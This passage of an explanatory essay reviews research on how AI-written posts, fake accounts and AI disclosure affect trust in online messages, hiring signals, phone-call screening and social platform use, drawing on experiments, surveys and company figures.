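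Joos and colleagues found almost no difference in trust, though they had predicted that people would trust the altered posts more because those posts would be clearer. Altered posts scored 0.016 of a point higher on trust, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125, so any average effect is probably smaller than an eighth of a point either way. Ratings of transparency, meaning how openly a post shows what it is based on, barely differed either.

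Of the 856 guesses about authorship, 49.1% were right, 37.7% were wrong and 13.2% were "don't know". Joos and colleagues call this near chance, but the figure is hard to interpret because three of every four posts were altered. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. Participants said AI had been involved in 43% of the altered posts and 22% of the untouched ones. They noticed some difference, but missed or could not decide about more than half of the altered posts. When in doubt, they tended to assume a human had written the post.

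Participants still flagged 44.6% of posts as AI when the model had been told not to sound like AI, compared with 38.7% of posts it had only refined.

Telling the AI to add an idea had the most worrying effect. The AI made something up and put it under a real person's name, and readers could not know that the idea wasn't the author's. They rated these posts about 0.23 of a point higher on trust and 0.24 higher on transparency than posts the AI had only refined. But the refined posts had scored slightly below the human originals, and none of the four instructions by itself made a significant difference compared with the originals. Of the eight combinations of model and instruction, only Claude with the added idea beat the originals on both measures. The experiment is good evidence that readers don't penalise invented material, and weaker evidence that they prefer it to what people write.

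The study used only six posts, and which post people rated explained about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, while AI involvement explained less than 0.1%. The posts had no author names, so readers could not notice that a colleague suddenly sounded different. People who later said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did give the altered ones lower ratings. The researchers did not try to make anyone suspicious, so this is only a correlation, but other experiments have tested suspicion directly.

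### The replicant effect

"Trust" can refer to a message, its sender, the platform that carries it or people in general. A reader can think a post is false without doubting its author, or distrust an author without distrusting the site.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) measured trust in the sender by showing people in the United States the profiles of Airbnb hosts, who rent out rooms or homes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the host would keep a clean and safe home, care about their needs and deal with them honestly. Real hosts had written every profile, so only participants' beliefs about AI could differ.

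In the first study, half of the participants believed that an AI system had written all the profiles, and the other half believed that the hosts had. Both groups gave the same average rating, 66.64.

In the second study, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, but not which were which. The more a participant suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. For hosts with appealing profiles, trust fell by about 2.5 points for each step on a six-point scale of suspicion. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the distrust, because participants may have assumed that AI wrote the profiles they disliked.

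The third study dealt with that problem by randomly assigning people to different beliefs. It used 30 new profiles, half of which other readers had found AI-like and half humanlike. People who believed hosts had written all the profiles rated the AI-like ones slightly higher, at 71.1 against 69.3. When people believed the profiles were a mixture of AI and human writing, the AI-like ones lost about 3 points relative to the humanlike ones. They lost 4.4 points if they carried a label, and 5.0 if participants had to say how likely AI was before rating the host. The smallest of these effects is significant only in an analysis that accounts for some people being more trusting than others.

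The researchers called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. It is the best experimental support for the forecast's third link, because it shows that people can lose trust in real humans when no fakes are present. But people who believed that AI had written some profiles became warier only of the hosts who seemed artificial, and their trust in hosts with humanlike profiles did not fall significantly.

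The first study also complicates the forecast. If people distrust AI writing only when it sits beside human writing, a site where everyone openly used AI might cause less suspicion than one where half did. According to Joos and colleagues, a later experiment on video calls by Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch similarly found that AI-altered video reduced trust most when people also saw unaltered video.

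The effect of random assignment was only a few points out of 100, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would refuse to rent the room. Some participants said they distrusted the AI-like profiles for lacking emotion. Others resented the host for taking a shortcut, which one called "a bit lazy".

### Admitting to AI use

Disclosing AI use also reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The people being judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors, and the tasks ranged from writing to data analysis and art. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

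Being found out using AI reduced trust even more than admitting it did. A user who expects nobody to notice still has a reason to stay silent, and the detection experiments suggest that people often don't notice. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* says it is unknown whether the loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more widespread.

Studies of trust in messages, rather than in their senders, have mixed results. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes 2022 research in which people believed news less when they thought AI had produced it. But according to Joos and colleagues, when Li and Yang (2024) labelled both AI-made misinformation and human writing as AI-generated, the label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the text.

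A null result can also come from a study that is too small. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, showed 26 people, mostly science and engineering students, 18 text messages with labels that said AI had helped, said it had not, or said nothing about it. They rated each message's tone, clarity and success in conveying what the writer meant, but not trust. Diamond found no significant differences, though messages with an AI label scored slightly lower overall than those labelled as human on all three measures. For clarity, the data are compatible with the AI label causing anything from a small gain to a loss of more than 0.8 of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, so the evidence is too weak to support the title's claim of no effect.

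### When nobody mentions AI

Diamond describes earlier work by Hohenstein and colleagues on "smart replies", the short answers that a messaging app suggests. People thought less of a chat partner they believed was using smart replies, but the partner's actual use of them improved people's impressions.

The strongest evidence for this is from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked British adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political issue and to edit an AI-written version until it reflected what they thought. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. These readers found the same writers clearer, more confident, friendlier and better educated when they had used AI.

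In June 2026 the researchers tested trust with real money. Each of 802 readers had 20p and could send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it or keep it all, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The increase was 2.49p when AI had greatly changed the impression a writer gave, and 0.58p when it had changed it little.

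This result fits with the LinkedIn experiment, where AI mostly kept the author's content and trust barely changed. Together they suggest that AI writing doesn't put readers off as long as they aren't thinking about AI, and that it sometimes wins them over. If so, instinct is poor protection against AI text, but the text can also spread through a site without lowering anyone's trust.

### Conversations with AI tools

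Reading a single paragraph is different from taking part in a discussion where several people are using AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a small discussion site and divided 680 Americans into groups of five. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or prompts to start a conversation.

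The tools increased activity. Comments were longer in all four kinds of group, averaging 29 words with the chatbot, compared with 19 without AI. With the chatbot or the suggested replies, people reported that AI would make them more likely to join online discussions. The conversation prompts spread the discussion more evenly among members.

None of the tools improved participants' opinions of the comments, and those in the chatbot and conversation-prompt groups found them less informative and lower in quality. Every tool increased "dislike" reactions. Møller and colleagues also found that conversations got worse after AI entered a thread, even among people who were not using it.

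Participants were also more suspicious in the groups with AI tools, where they believed that between 38% and 44% of the others were using AI. Even in the groups without the tools, they believed that 13.8% were.

This experiment comes closest of these to measuring what AI does to a platform, but participants rated comments, not the platform, and could not leave for another. They also said they would use such tools if social media sites offered them, with average scores between 3.5 and 4 out of 5. People can therefore find a discussion worse and still want the tools that made it worse, so these results give little reason to expect them to log off.

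### Real people under suspicion

If readers suspect writing that sounds like AI, they will suspect some people who didn't use it. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) uses the term "perceptual harms" for the harm people suffer when others think they used AI, whether or not they did.

The researchers invented freelance writers and gave each a photo, a name and a press release as a work sample. Humans had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and replacing common words with rarer ones, such as "friendly" with "affable". Participants then rated how likely it was that AI had written each sample, how good the sample was and whether they would hire the writer.

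They suspected male freelancers 42.2% of the time and women 35.3%. The gap came from the samples that sounded like AI, since men and women drew about equal suspicion for the ordinary ones. Freelancers with East Asian names and photos drew more suspicion than white freelancers (42.0% against 35.1%), but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style. Suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and white freelancers.

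Participants who suspected AI use judged writers more harshly, whoever the writer was. Those who were sure that a human had written the sample put their chance of hiring the writer at around 70 to 80 out of 100, compared with about 40 for those who strongly suspected AI. Part of that gap may arise because readers who find a press release dull then conclude that AI wrote it. The researchers had also raised the possibility of AI use, so suspicion was probably more common in the study than in everyday reading.

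Detection software also wrongly flags people's writing as AI-generated. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a test of an old OpenAI detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general, a gap of only four posts in a thousand. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written.

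Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes a wider version of this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. She calls it the "Cylon problem", after the machines in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that pass for human. Online, she argues, nobody can be quite sure whether a person or a post is real, and this encourages constant suspicion. Real work suffers when people wrongly call it fake or when imitations bury it. Dishonest people can also plausibly dismiss an opponent's genuine statement as AI.

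Her main example is McClatchy, the American company that owns the *Miami Herald*. It introduced an AI tool that turns reporters' work into new articles, and its managers wanted to publish these articles under the reporters' names. Journalists at several of its papers refused to let the company use their bylines. A reader who hears about this has reason to doubt the next article by any of those reporters, including the ones who refused.

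Viljoen explains how doubt could spread from fakes to real people, but she does not measure how many readers feel it. The LinkedIn experiment suggests that people are not yet constantly suspicious, at least on a professional network. Participants labeled human-written posts "human" three times as often as "AI".

### Trust in platforms and in people generally

The experiments disagree less than they seem to once one compares what participants knew about AI and what they were judging.

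| Study | What participants knew or believed about AI | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | AI wrote all the profiles | Sender | No change |
| Jakesch and colleagues | AI wrote some of the profiles | Sender | Lower trust in those who seemed AI-like |
| Schilke and Reimann | The sender admitted using it | Sender | Lower trust |
| Kadoma and colleagues | The writer might have used it | Message, and whether to hire the sender | Lower ratings for suspected writers |
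| Møller and colleagues | Their group had AI tools | Messages in a discussion | No better, and worse with some tools |
| Diamond | Labels on some messages | Message, but not trust in it | No detectable change |
| Joos and colleagues | Nothing | Message and sender together | No detectable change |
| Röttger and colleagues | Nothing | Sender, with money at stake | Higher trust |

None of these studies measured whether AI lowers trust in people in general. Jakesch and colleagues asked their Airbnb participants how much they trusted other people, but used the answers to help explain the ratings of hosts, which were higher among more trusting participants. None of the studies asked people whether they trusted the platform, or followed them long enough to see whether their trust declined.

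The surveys that writers cite in this debate don't fill the gap, because they measure attitudes toward the technology. In a Pew Research Center poll that Viljoen cites, far more Americans were concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, which the Darden article quotes, found that 32% of Americans trust AI. Someone could give worried answers because of their job or their children's homework and still believe that the people in their online knitting group are real. Neither result shows whether they would reply to a message from a stranger.

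Questions about experience have a different weakness, because people can report only the AI they noticed. In a poll by *The Hollywood Reporter* and the Frost School of Music, which Viljoen also cites, 66% of people said they had never knowingly listened to AI-generated music. Testing the forecast with a survey would require asking similar people the same question about strangers online every year, and asking whether AI had changed their answers.

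### Detected fakes and imagined ones

People can lose trust without detecting any fakes. The Airbnb experiments used no fake profiles, but participants still rated real hosts as less trustworthy after the researchers told them that AI had written some of the profiles.

Believing that fakes are common is not enough to make people distrust everyone, though, since the humanlike hosts kept their ratings. Something similar seems to happen with AI labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in an experiment that Joos and colleagues summarise, found that labelling some content as AI made people see it as less authentic and the unlabelled content nearby as more authentic. Doubt about some senders can therefore raise trust in others, whether or not they deserve it.

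The belief that a site is full of bots also has to be on readers' minds as they read to affect their trust. People who use the site every day may hold that belief and still scroll past the next post without asking who wrote it. Exposing AI use could change that, since people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments were trusted least when their AI use was found out. But exposure would have to happen often, or to someone readers cared about, before they became wary of strangers they had no particular reason to doubt.

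## How fakes lower the value of real people's messages

People who suspect that many of the strangers writing to them are fake have to decide whom to answer, and some real people will go unanswered. Doucet explains this with the market for lemons, but without numbers. The original model is quantitative, and adapting it to messages can show how many fakes it takes before answering strangers is no longer worthwhile.

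### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), imagined a used-car market in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. A car of quality 1, for example, is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer. The owner and the buyer would both gain from the sale of any car at a price between their two valuations.

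Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars for sale range from 0 to 1 and have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values the average car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, more owners keep their cars, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers value the average car at about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and buyers value the average car at only three quarters of p, so nobody buys, although every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

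The market fails because owners of good cars know their cars are good and withdraw them from sale. If sellers knew as little as buyers, they would value an untested car at 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and the two would trade.

The complete collapse also depends on the numbers Akerlof chose, because lemons do less damage when buyers badly want the goods. If buyers valued cars at more than twice their quality, the average car for sale would always be worth more to them than its price, and trade would survive.

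Akerlof extended the model to dishonesty in general, writing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". He counted the lost honest trade as a cost of fraud, in addition to the victims' losses. With fake accounts, the comparable loss falls on real strangers whose messages go unopened.

### When a stranger's message is worth answering

Messages have no price, but Doucet points out that someone who answers a phone call pays for it with their time. The same is true of a message. Let q be the share of unknown senders who are real. An exchange with a real person is worth v, an exchange with a fake one costs L, and opening any message costs c. On average, answering pays when

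qv − (1 − q)L − c ≥ 0, or q ≥ (c + L)/(v + L).

If v is 10, L is 5 and c is 1, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. When half of the senders are real, each answer brings an average gain of 1.5. When 30% are real, each answer brings an average loss of 1.5, so a sensible person ignores everyone, including the real senders.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a fake does. If a fake only wastes the time it takes to open the message, L is 0 and answering is worthwhile as long as at least one sender in ten is real. If a fake might empty a bank account and L is 50, at least 85% of senders must be real. Dull AI comments should therefore drive people away much more slowly than romance scams do.

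People act on their estimate of q, which may be wrong. Those who overestimate the number of fakes ignore strangers worth answering, while those who underestimate it keep answering when it isn't worthwhile.

The damage can also outlast the fakes that caused it. Imagine a site where 500 real people and 500 fake accounts write to strangers. Half of the senders are real, so people answer. Then the number of fakes rises to 800, which lowers the real share to 38%. That is just under the threshold, so people stop answering. Without replies, real senders have little reason to continue. Suppose 200 of them quit, which cuts the real share to 27%. If the site then deletes the 300 new fakes, only 300 of the remaining 800 senders, or 37.5%, are real. People still don't answer, even though the number of fakes is back to 500.

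A real site would probably decline less abruptly, because people differ in how much they want to hear from strangers. Those who want it most keep answering after others stop, which gives some real senders a reason to stay. Operators of fake accounts need replies too, so some will leave when replies become rare. But when an account costs 11 cents to verify, an operator needs very few replies to cover the cost.

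### What a filter does

Now suppose a filter lets through 90% of real senders and 10% of fakes. If 30 of 100 messages are from real people and 70 are from fakes, the filter passes 27 real messages and 7 fake ones, which raises q from 0.3 to about 0.79. Answering all 100 messages would have lost a total of 150, while answering the remaining 34 gains 201.

With the same starting mix, a weaker filter would still make answering worthwhile, as long as it let through less than about 58% of the fakes. However many fakes it stops, it also blocks three of the 30 real senders, who may not know why.

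If real senders could easily prove that they were real, the process would run in reverse. An economics lecture from MIT describes the "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. Sellers of the best goods prove their quality, sellers of the next best do the same so that buyers don't mistake their goods for worse ones, and eventually buyers assume that anyone who offers no proof has something to hide. On a site where people could easily prove they were human, a real person who preferred to stay anonymous would look like a bot.

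### Unanswered phone calls

Phone users faced this problem long before chatbots. Doucet recalls that in the early 1990s he would never have thought to ignore a call, because about 90% of calls came from someone his family knew. By July 2020, 80% of Americans generally didn't answer mobile calls from unknown numbers, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020), a survey of 10,211 adults.

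Later polls had similar results. In February 2026, *42% of People Never Answer Calls from Numbers They Don't Recognize* (Collins, 2026) reported that another 34% of Americans rarely answer them. In Britain, 69% of adults told YouGov (2025) that they wouldn't typically answer. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but most Americans had stopped answering unknown numbers before AI voices became cheap, so automated calls and human scammers were enough to make them stop.

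Most people kept the phone and changed how strangers could reach them. In Pew's survey, 67% left an unknown call unanswered but checked for a voicemail, and only 14% ignored the voicemail too. Hiya, which sells caller identification, found a similar habit in six countries. In its *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel*, 14% of people answer an unknown call immediately, 28% reject it and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a message. Doucet mentions contact lists, caller ID and scheduled calls. Among British landline users who have caller display and ever answer the phone, just over 90% use the display at least sometimes to decide whether to pick up, according to *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* from the DRCF, a forum of regulators.

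Voicemail filters calls because leaving a message takes the caller's time. A hospital will usually leave one, but someone using a program to make a million calls once had little to gain from doing so. Cheap voice cloning weakens that filter, since a convincing personal message no longer takes a person's time.

The filters also block important callers. ConsumerAffairs reports a survey by the privacy company Cloaked in which 66% of Americans had missed an important call while screening for spam or fraud, most often from health care providers, followed by employers. The figure includes anyone who has ever missed such a call, so it doesn't show how often real callers fail to get through. Public health officials had the same problem in 2020, when some struggled to reach people exposed to COVID-19.

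Suspicion alone doesn't explain who answers unknown calls in Pew's data. Black, Hispanic and lower-income Americans were more likely than others to think that people often impersonate someone to steal personal information, but they were also more likely to answer these calls. The model can account for this only if they had more to gain from a real call or more to lose by missing one. Collins similarly guesses that Generation Z, the age group most likely to pick up, may expect more calls from people who aren't close friends. Pew also cautions that people ignore calls for other reasons, such as work and daily routine.

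Evidence from phones supports the prediction that fakes make it harder for real strangers to get through, but not the prediction that people then replace calls with meetings. The surveys show people turning to voicemail and caller ID instead.

### Cover letters after AI writing tools

Cover letters used to help employers tell applicants apart because a good one took effort. Economists call this a costly signal, following Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a signal is credible when it is easier for capable people to send. If a chatbot lets everyone write a good letter with little effort, employers should stop paying attention to these letters.

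In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out during this period, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers can't see which freelancers used it.

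The researchers had a language model grade letters on nine points, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. Tailoring counted double, but a letter that nearly copied the worker's other letters got no credit for tailoring. The researchers also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the job, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

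Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a cut of about $15. Before ChatGPT, better letters also predicted which workers would finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period they didn't. Among letters written with the site's own tool, those that took workers less time scored higher. Scores varied more than before, so the letters had not all become alike, but the differences no longer helped an employer find a good worker.

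Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without letters. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Good workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, so they could not win on price alone. These percentages come from the simulation, not from the actual market, where letters had lost much of their value but not all of it.

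*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured what happened on the same site when the tool arrived, using 5.8 million bids on PHP programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52%. The drop came within a month and was largest among experienced employers. It also applied to letters written without the tool. Those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell the difference, so they would have discounted the letters of workers who wrote careful ones themselves just as much.

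Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site became 22% stronger, which helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

Neither study found that the market collapsed as Akerlof's did. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they call this preliminary. That is consistent with the simulation, in which hiring fell by only 1.5% and the main change was in who got the work. There is also little sign that good applicants left the market, as Akerlof's honest sellers did. Galdin and Silbert counted 92,000 applicants before ChatGPT and about 135,000 after it, although the higher total could hide the departure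 of some good ones.

A flood of messages makes each one less valuable, even if every sender is real and nobody distrusts them. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, while employers filled jobs almost as often as before. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its old level, almost entirely because of the extra competition.

AI doesn't always devalue good writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters reading cover letters valued a good human-written letter more after learning that applicants were using AI. It also found that AI improved weak applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that matter little, so it didn't win them more interviews. But careful writers benefit only if recruiters can recognise their letters as human, and employers on Freelancer.com had no reliable way to do that.

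Employers can ask for something harder to fake. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations, live tests, or paying someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. All of these take more of the employer's time, but none requires meeting in person.

### Accusations in book reviews

For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. He used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and checked a sample of the scores by hand.

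Only 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, met his threshold for suspicion, and two of those contained no such accusation. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews, all about three titles). No other category exceeded 6%. In gardening, which came second, reviewers complained of pictures of the wrong plants and authors who didn't seem to exist.

Some of the accusations were certainly false, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer in 2024 said that AI had generated most of a book published in 2018, and another in 2025 said that a book from 2019 read as if it came from ChatGPT. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is becoming a way to call writing dull.

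Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt a book's sales rank. Books with accusations had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller list, compared with 7 for the others, a difference well within chance. The most accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had a rating of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so he could show that some books sell well despite accusations, but not how many others failed because of them.

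Dibia also describes research by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. Books with a lot of detected AI text sold in large numbers and took top positions from books with none. None of the AI books carried a disclosure. Human authors lost sales because readers bought the AI books, whereas good sellers in Akerlof's market lose because buyers stop buying.

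### Where the comparison with used cars breaks down

Most messages that people care about come from someone they know. For a friend's account, q is close to 1, so answering is worthwhile however many bots are elsewhere on the site. A cloned voice or a stolen account can lower q even for a friend, but the recipient can check by asking something only the two of them know. The lemons problem is therefore worst for people trying to meet someone new, such as freelancers without reviews, people on dating apps and those who have just moved to a city.

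Reputation helps people judge strangers too. The buyers in Akerlof's model learn nothing about a seller before they buy, while an online account usually has a history. Akerlof noted that merchants who can judge and guarantee quality can profit from it. But Doucet's trout-fishing accounts exist to fake an account's history, and how hard that is depends on what the reputation consists of. Ratings from employers who paid for finished work are much harder to get than months of posts, which are now easy to generate.

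The model also assumes that a fake is worth less than nothing to the person who receives it, which is often untrue of things people read or watch for pleasure. Suppose an AI-made joke is worth 4 to a reader, where a fake stranger would have meant a loss of 5. Even if every post in the feed is fake, the reader gains 4 and loses 1 by looking, so scrolling is worthwhile at any value of q. Automated messages can also be useful. Of the 3.8 billion robocalls that Americans received in February 2026, 42% were notifications or payment reminders, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026).

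The threshold therefore applies to dating, hiring, lending and friendship, where the point is to deal with a particular real person. It matters much less for a feed of recipes and funny videos. People can lose interest in strangers' messages on a platform and still watch its videos for hours.

### When doubt helps a trusted source

Fakes can increase demand for reliable online sources if people value those sources more when everything else becomes doubtful. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper.

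In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, accepted an invitation to take a short quiz. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The other half saw pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries they came from. The first group got 28% of answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the other group got 88%.

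The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also reduced their trust in every news source and social network in the survey, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, whose rating fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Nevertheless, people who took the AI quiz used the newspaper more. The researchers could match the quiz to browsing and subscription records for about 6,000 people. In the three days after the AI quiz, those who took it made 2.5% more daily visits than the comparison group. The increase then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after about five days. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, the proportion still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. When asked, though, people who took the AI quiz weren't willing to pay more for news.

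Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper loses less reliability than its rivals. Readers trust the paper a little less but need it more. In the forecast, lower trust leads to lower use, but here use rose as trust fell.

The result may not extend far beyond loyal readers. Nearly everyone in the experiment already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. The researchers asked about trust in Instagram, TikTok and X but didn't track whether people used them less. A second survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. The concern may have worn off, or readers in both groups may by then have known how convincing AI pictures are.

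## Whether people are using social platforms less

As the newspaper experiment showed, falling trust is not evidence of falling use. "Use" covers at least four things: how many people open an app, how long they stay, whether they post, and whether people who know each other reply to one another. Someone who watches videos for two hours a night but never posts or answers a friend is a heavy user by the first two measures but has withdrawn by the last two.

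### Daily users

The number of registered accounts is the least informative measure of how much people use a platform, because it can include fake accounts and people who signed up once and never returned. LinkedIn, for example, has more than 1.3 billion registered users, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

Meta publishes a better number, which is how many people use at least one of its apps on an average day. Meta (2025) reported 3.54 billion for September 2025, and Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives 3.64 billion for September 2026. The total is still growing, but more slowly. Meta reported yearly growth of 8% for September 2025 and 7% for December. Meta (2026) then reported 4% for March, and growth was 3% in both June and September. Meta added about 260 million daily users in the year to September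 2025 and 100 million in the year to September 2026. The total fell by about 20 million between December and March, but by June it had more than recovered.

Slower growth is expected when Meta already reaches well over a third of humanity, so it is weak evidence of a retreat from social platforms. But the user count could also hide a retreat. Someone who abandons Facebook but keeps a family group chat on WhatsApp still counts as a daily user, so a move from open feeds to private groups would not lower the total. Meta can also gain users that its rivals lose. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Meta's announcement that Threads, its text-based network, has overtaken X in monthly users. India is now Meta's biggest market, so growth there could cover a decline elsewhere.

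A future fall in teenagers' use would also be hard to interpret. In August 2026 Meta settled a case with 48 American states over teenagers' mental health, and agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. If young people's use drops after that, the settlement will be an obvious explanation unrelated to bots.

### Time spent

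Time spent on Meta's apps has risen. In the third quarter of 2025 it rose 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that time on Instagram had grown by "double digits" worldwide over the year, and that time spent watching video on Facebook had grown by 9% worldwide and by more than 10% in the United States and Canada.

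The North American figure is the most useful of these for testing the forecast. English-speaking users there have seen AI-made posts for years, and Facebook probably has few new people left to recruit among them, so most of the increase likely comes from existing users watching more. But the figure covers only video, and people could be watching more clips from strangers while spending less time on their friends' posts.

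Li credited most of the Instagram increase to better recommendations. Meta now uses a language model to analyse every public post on Instagram. More than half of the recommended posts in the main feed are less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier. Even Meta's largest improvement to date in how it ranks short videos raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%, so double-digit growth requires many such changes, new users, or both.

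These are the company's own figures, which it chose to present to investors as percentages without the underlying hours. Some of the extra minutes may have come from other platforms, so the figures don't show whether people spend more time on social media in total. But they do show that a large and growing supply of AI-made material has not yet driven people away from the biggest group of apps.

### Posting

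Posting has declined, at least in Britain. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) summarises the British communications regulator's survey of 7,533 adults between late September and late November 2025. Of those who use the internet, 89% use at least one social media platform, and the share is 97% among people aged 16 to 34. But only 49% of social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. That 49% is equivalent to about 44% of all adults who are online.

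Ofcom changed its survey method between the two years and calls the trends "indicative". The share of people exploring new websites fell by a similar amount, from 70% to 56%. Either people have become more passive across the internet or the new method picks up less activity of every kind. The 12-point fall is large enough that the method may not account for all of it, but it is not a reliable measure of the size of the change.

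Ofcom's interviews follow about 20 people over many years. Some participants have stopped posting altogether. Others choose formats that disappear, such as Instagram Stories, over permanent posts on their profile.

### The reasons people give

Ofcom links posting less most directly to the record that posts leave. In the survey, 49% worried that their posts could cause them problems in future, up from 43% a year earlier. This worry is about real readers, such as an employer who looks through old posts, and it would exist even on a platform with no AI personas or fake engagement.

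People who cut their hours talk about spending too much time on screens. Two thirds of online adults said they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and 40% said they do so most days. The share of social media users who thought the platforms were good for their mental health fell from 42% to 36%. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed set time limits, delete apps or leave their phone at home when they go out. The share of online adults who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks fell from 72% to 59%. Worries about fakes and scams could be part of the reason, but the question is too broad to tell.

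Ofcom's summary doesn't list bots, AI-made posts or advertising among these worries. This is only modest evidence against the forecast, because people tend to report the worries a survey asks about. Privacy and fatigue are still the best-documented reasons for holding back in Britain. British adults are also taking up AI themselves, and 54% now use tools such as ChatGPT, so any distaste for AI posts exists alongside a willingness to use the technology.

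The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Internet, That Friend I Used to Know* forecasts an "unprecedented digital exodus", but doesn't expect bad AI content alone to cause it. The essay gives three causes: AI takes jobs done on computers, AI-made material ruins the quality of what is online, and people realise that social media harms their mental health. It concedes that people who don't notice the bots, or don't care, have no reason to go, and that those who lose an online job would come back in the evening for entertainment. Its forecast therefore depends on people leaving because of the harm to their mental health.

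### Replies between people

The fourth measure is the most relevant to human contact and the hardest to observe. Message counts come closest to capturing it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that WhatsApp had peaked at 30 million messages a second during the World Cup final. But that figure includes messages to and from companies, and more than a million businesses a week now use Meta's AI agents to talk to customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. A peak during a football match is also weak evidence of how much people message on an ordinary day.

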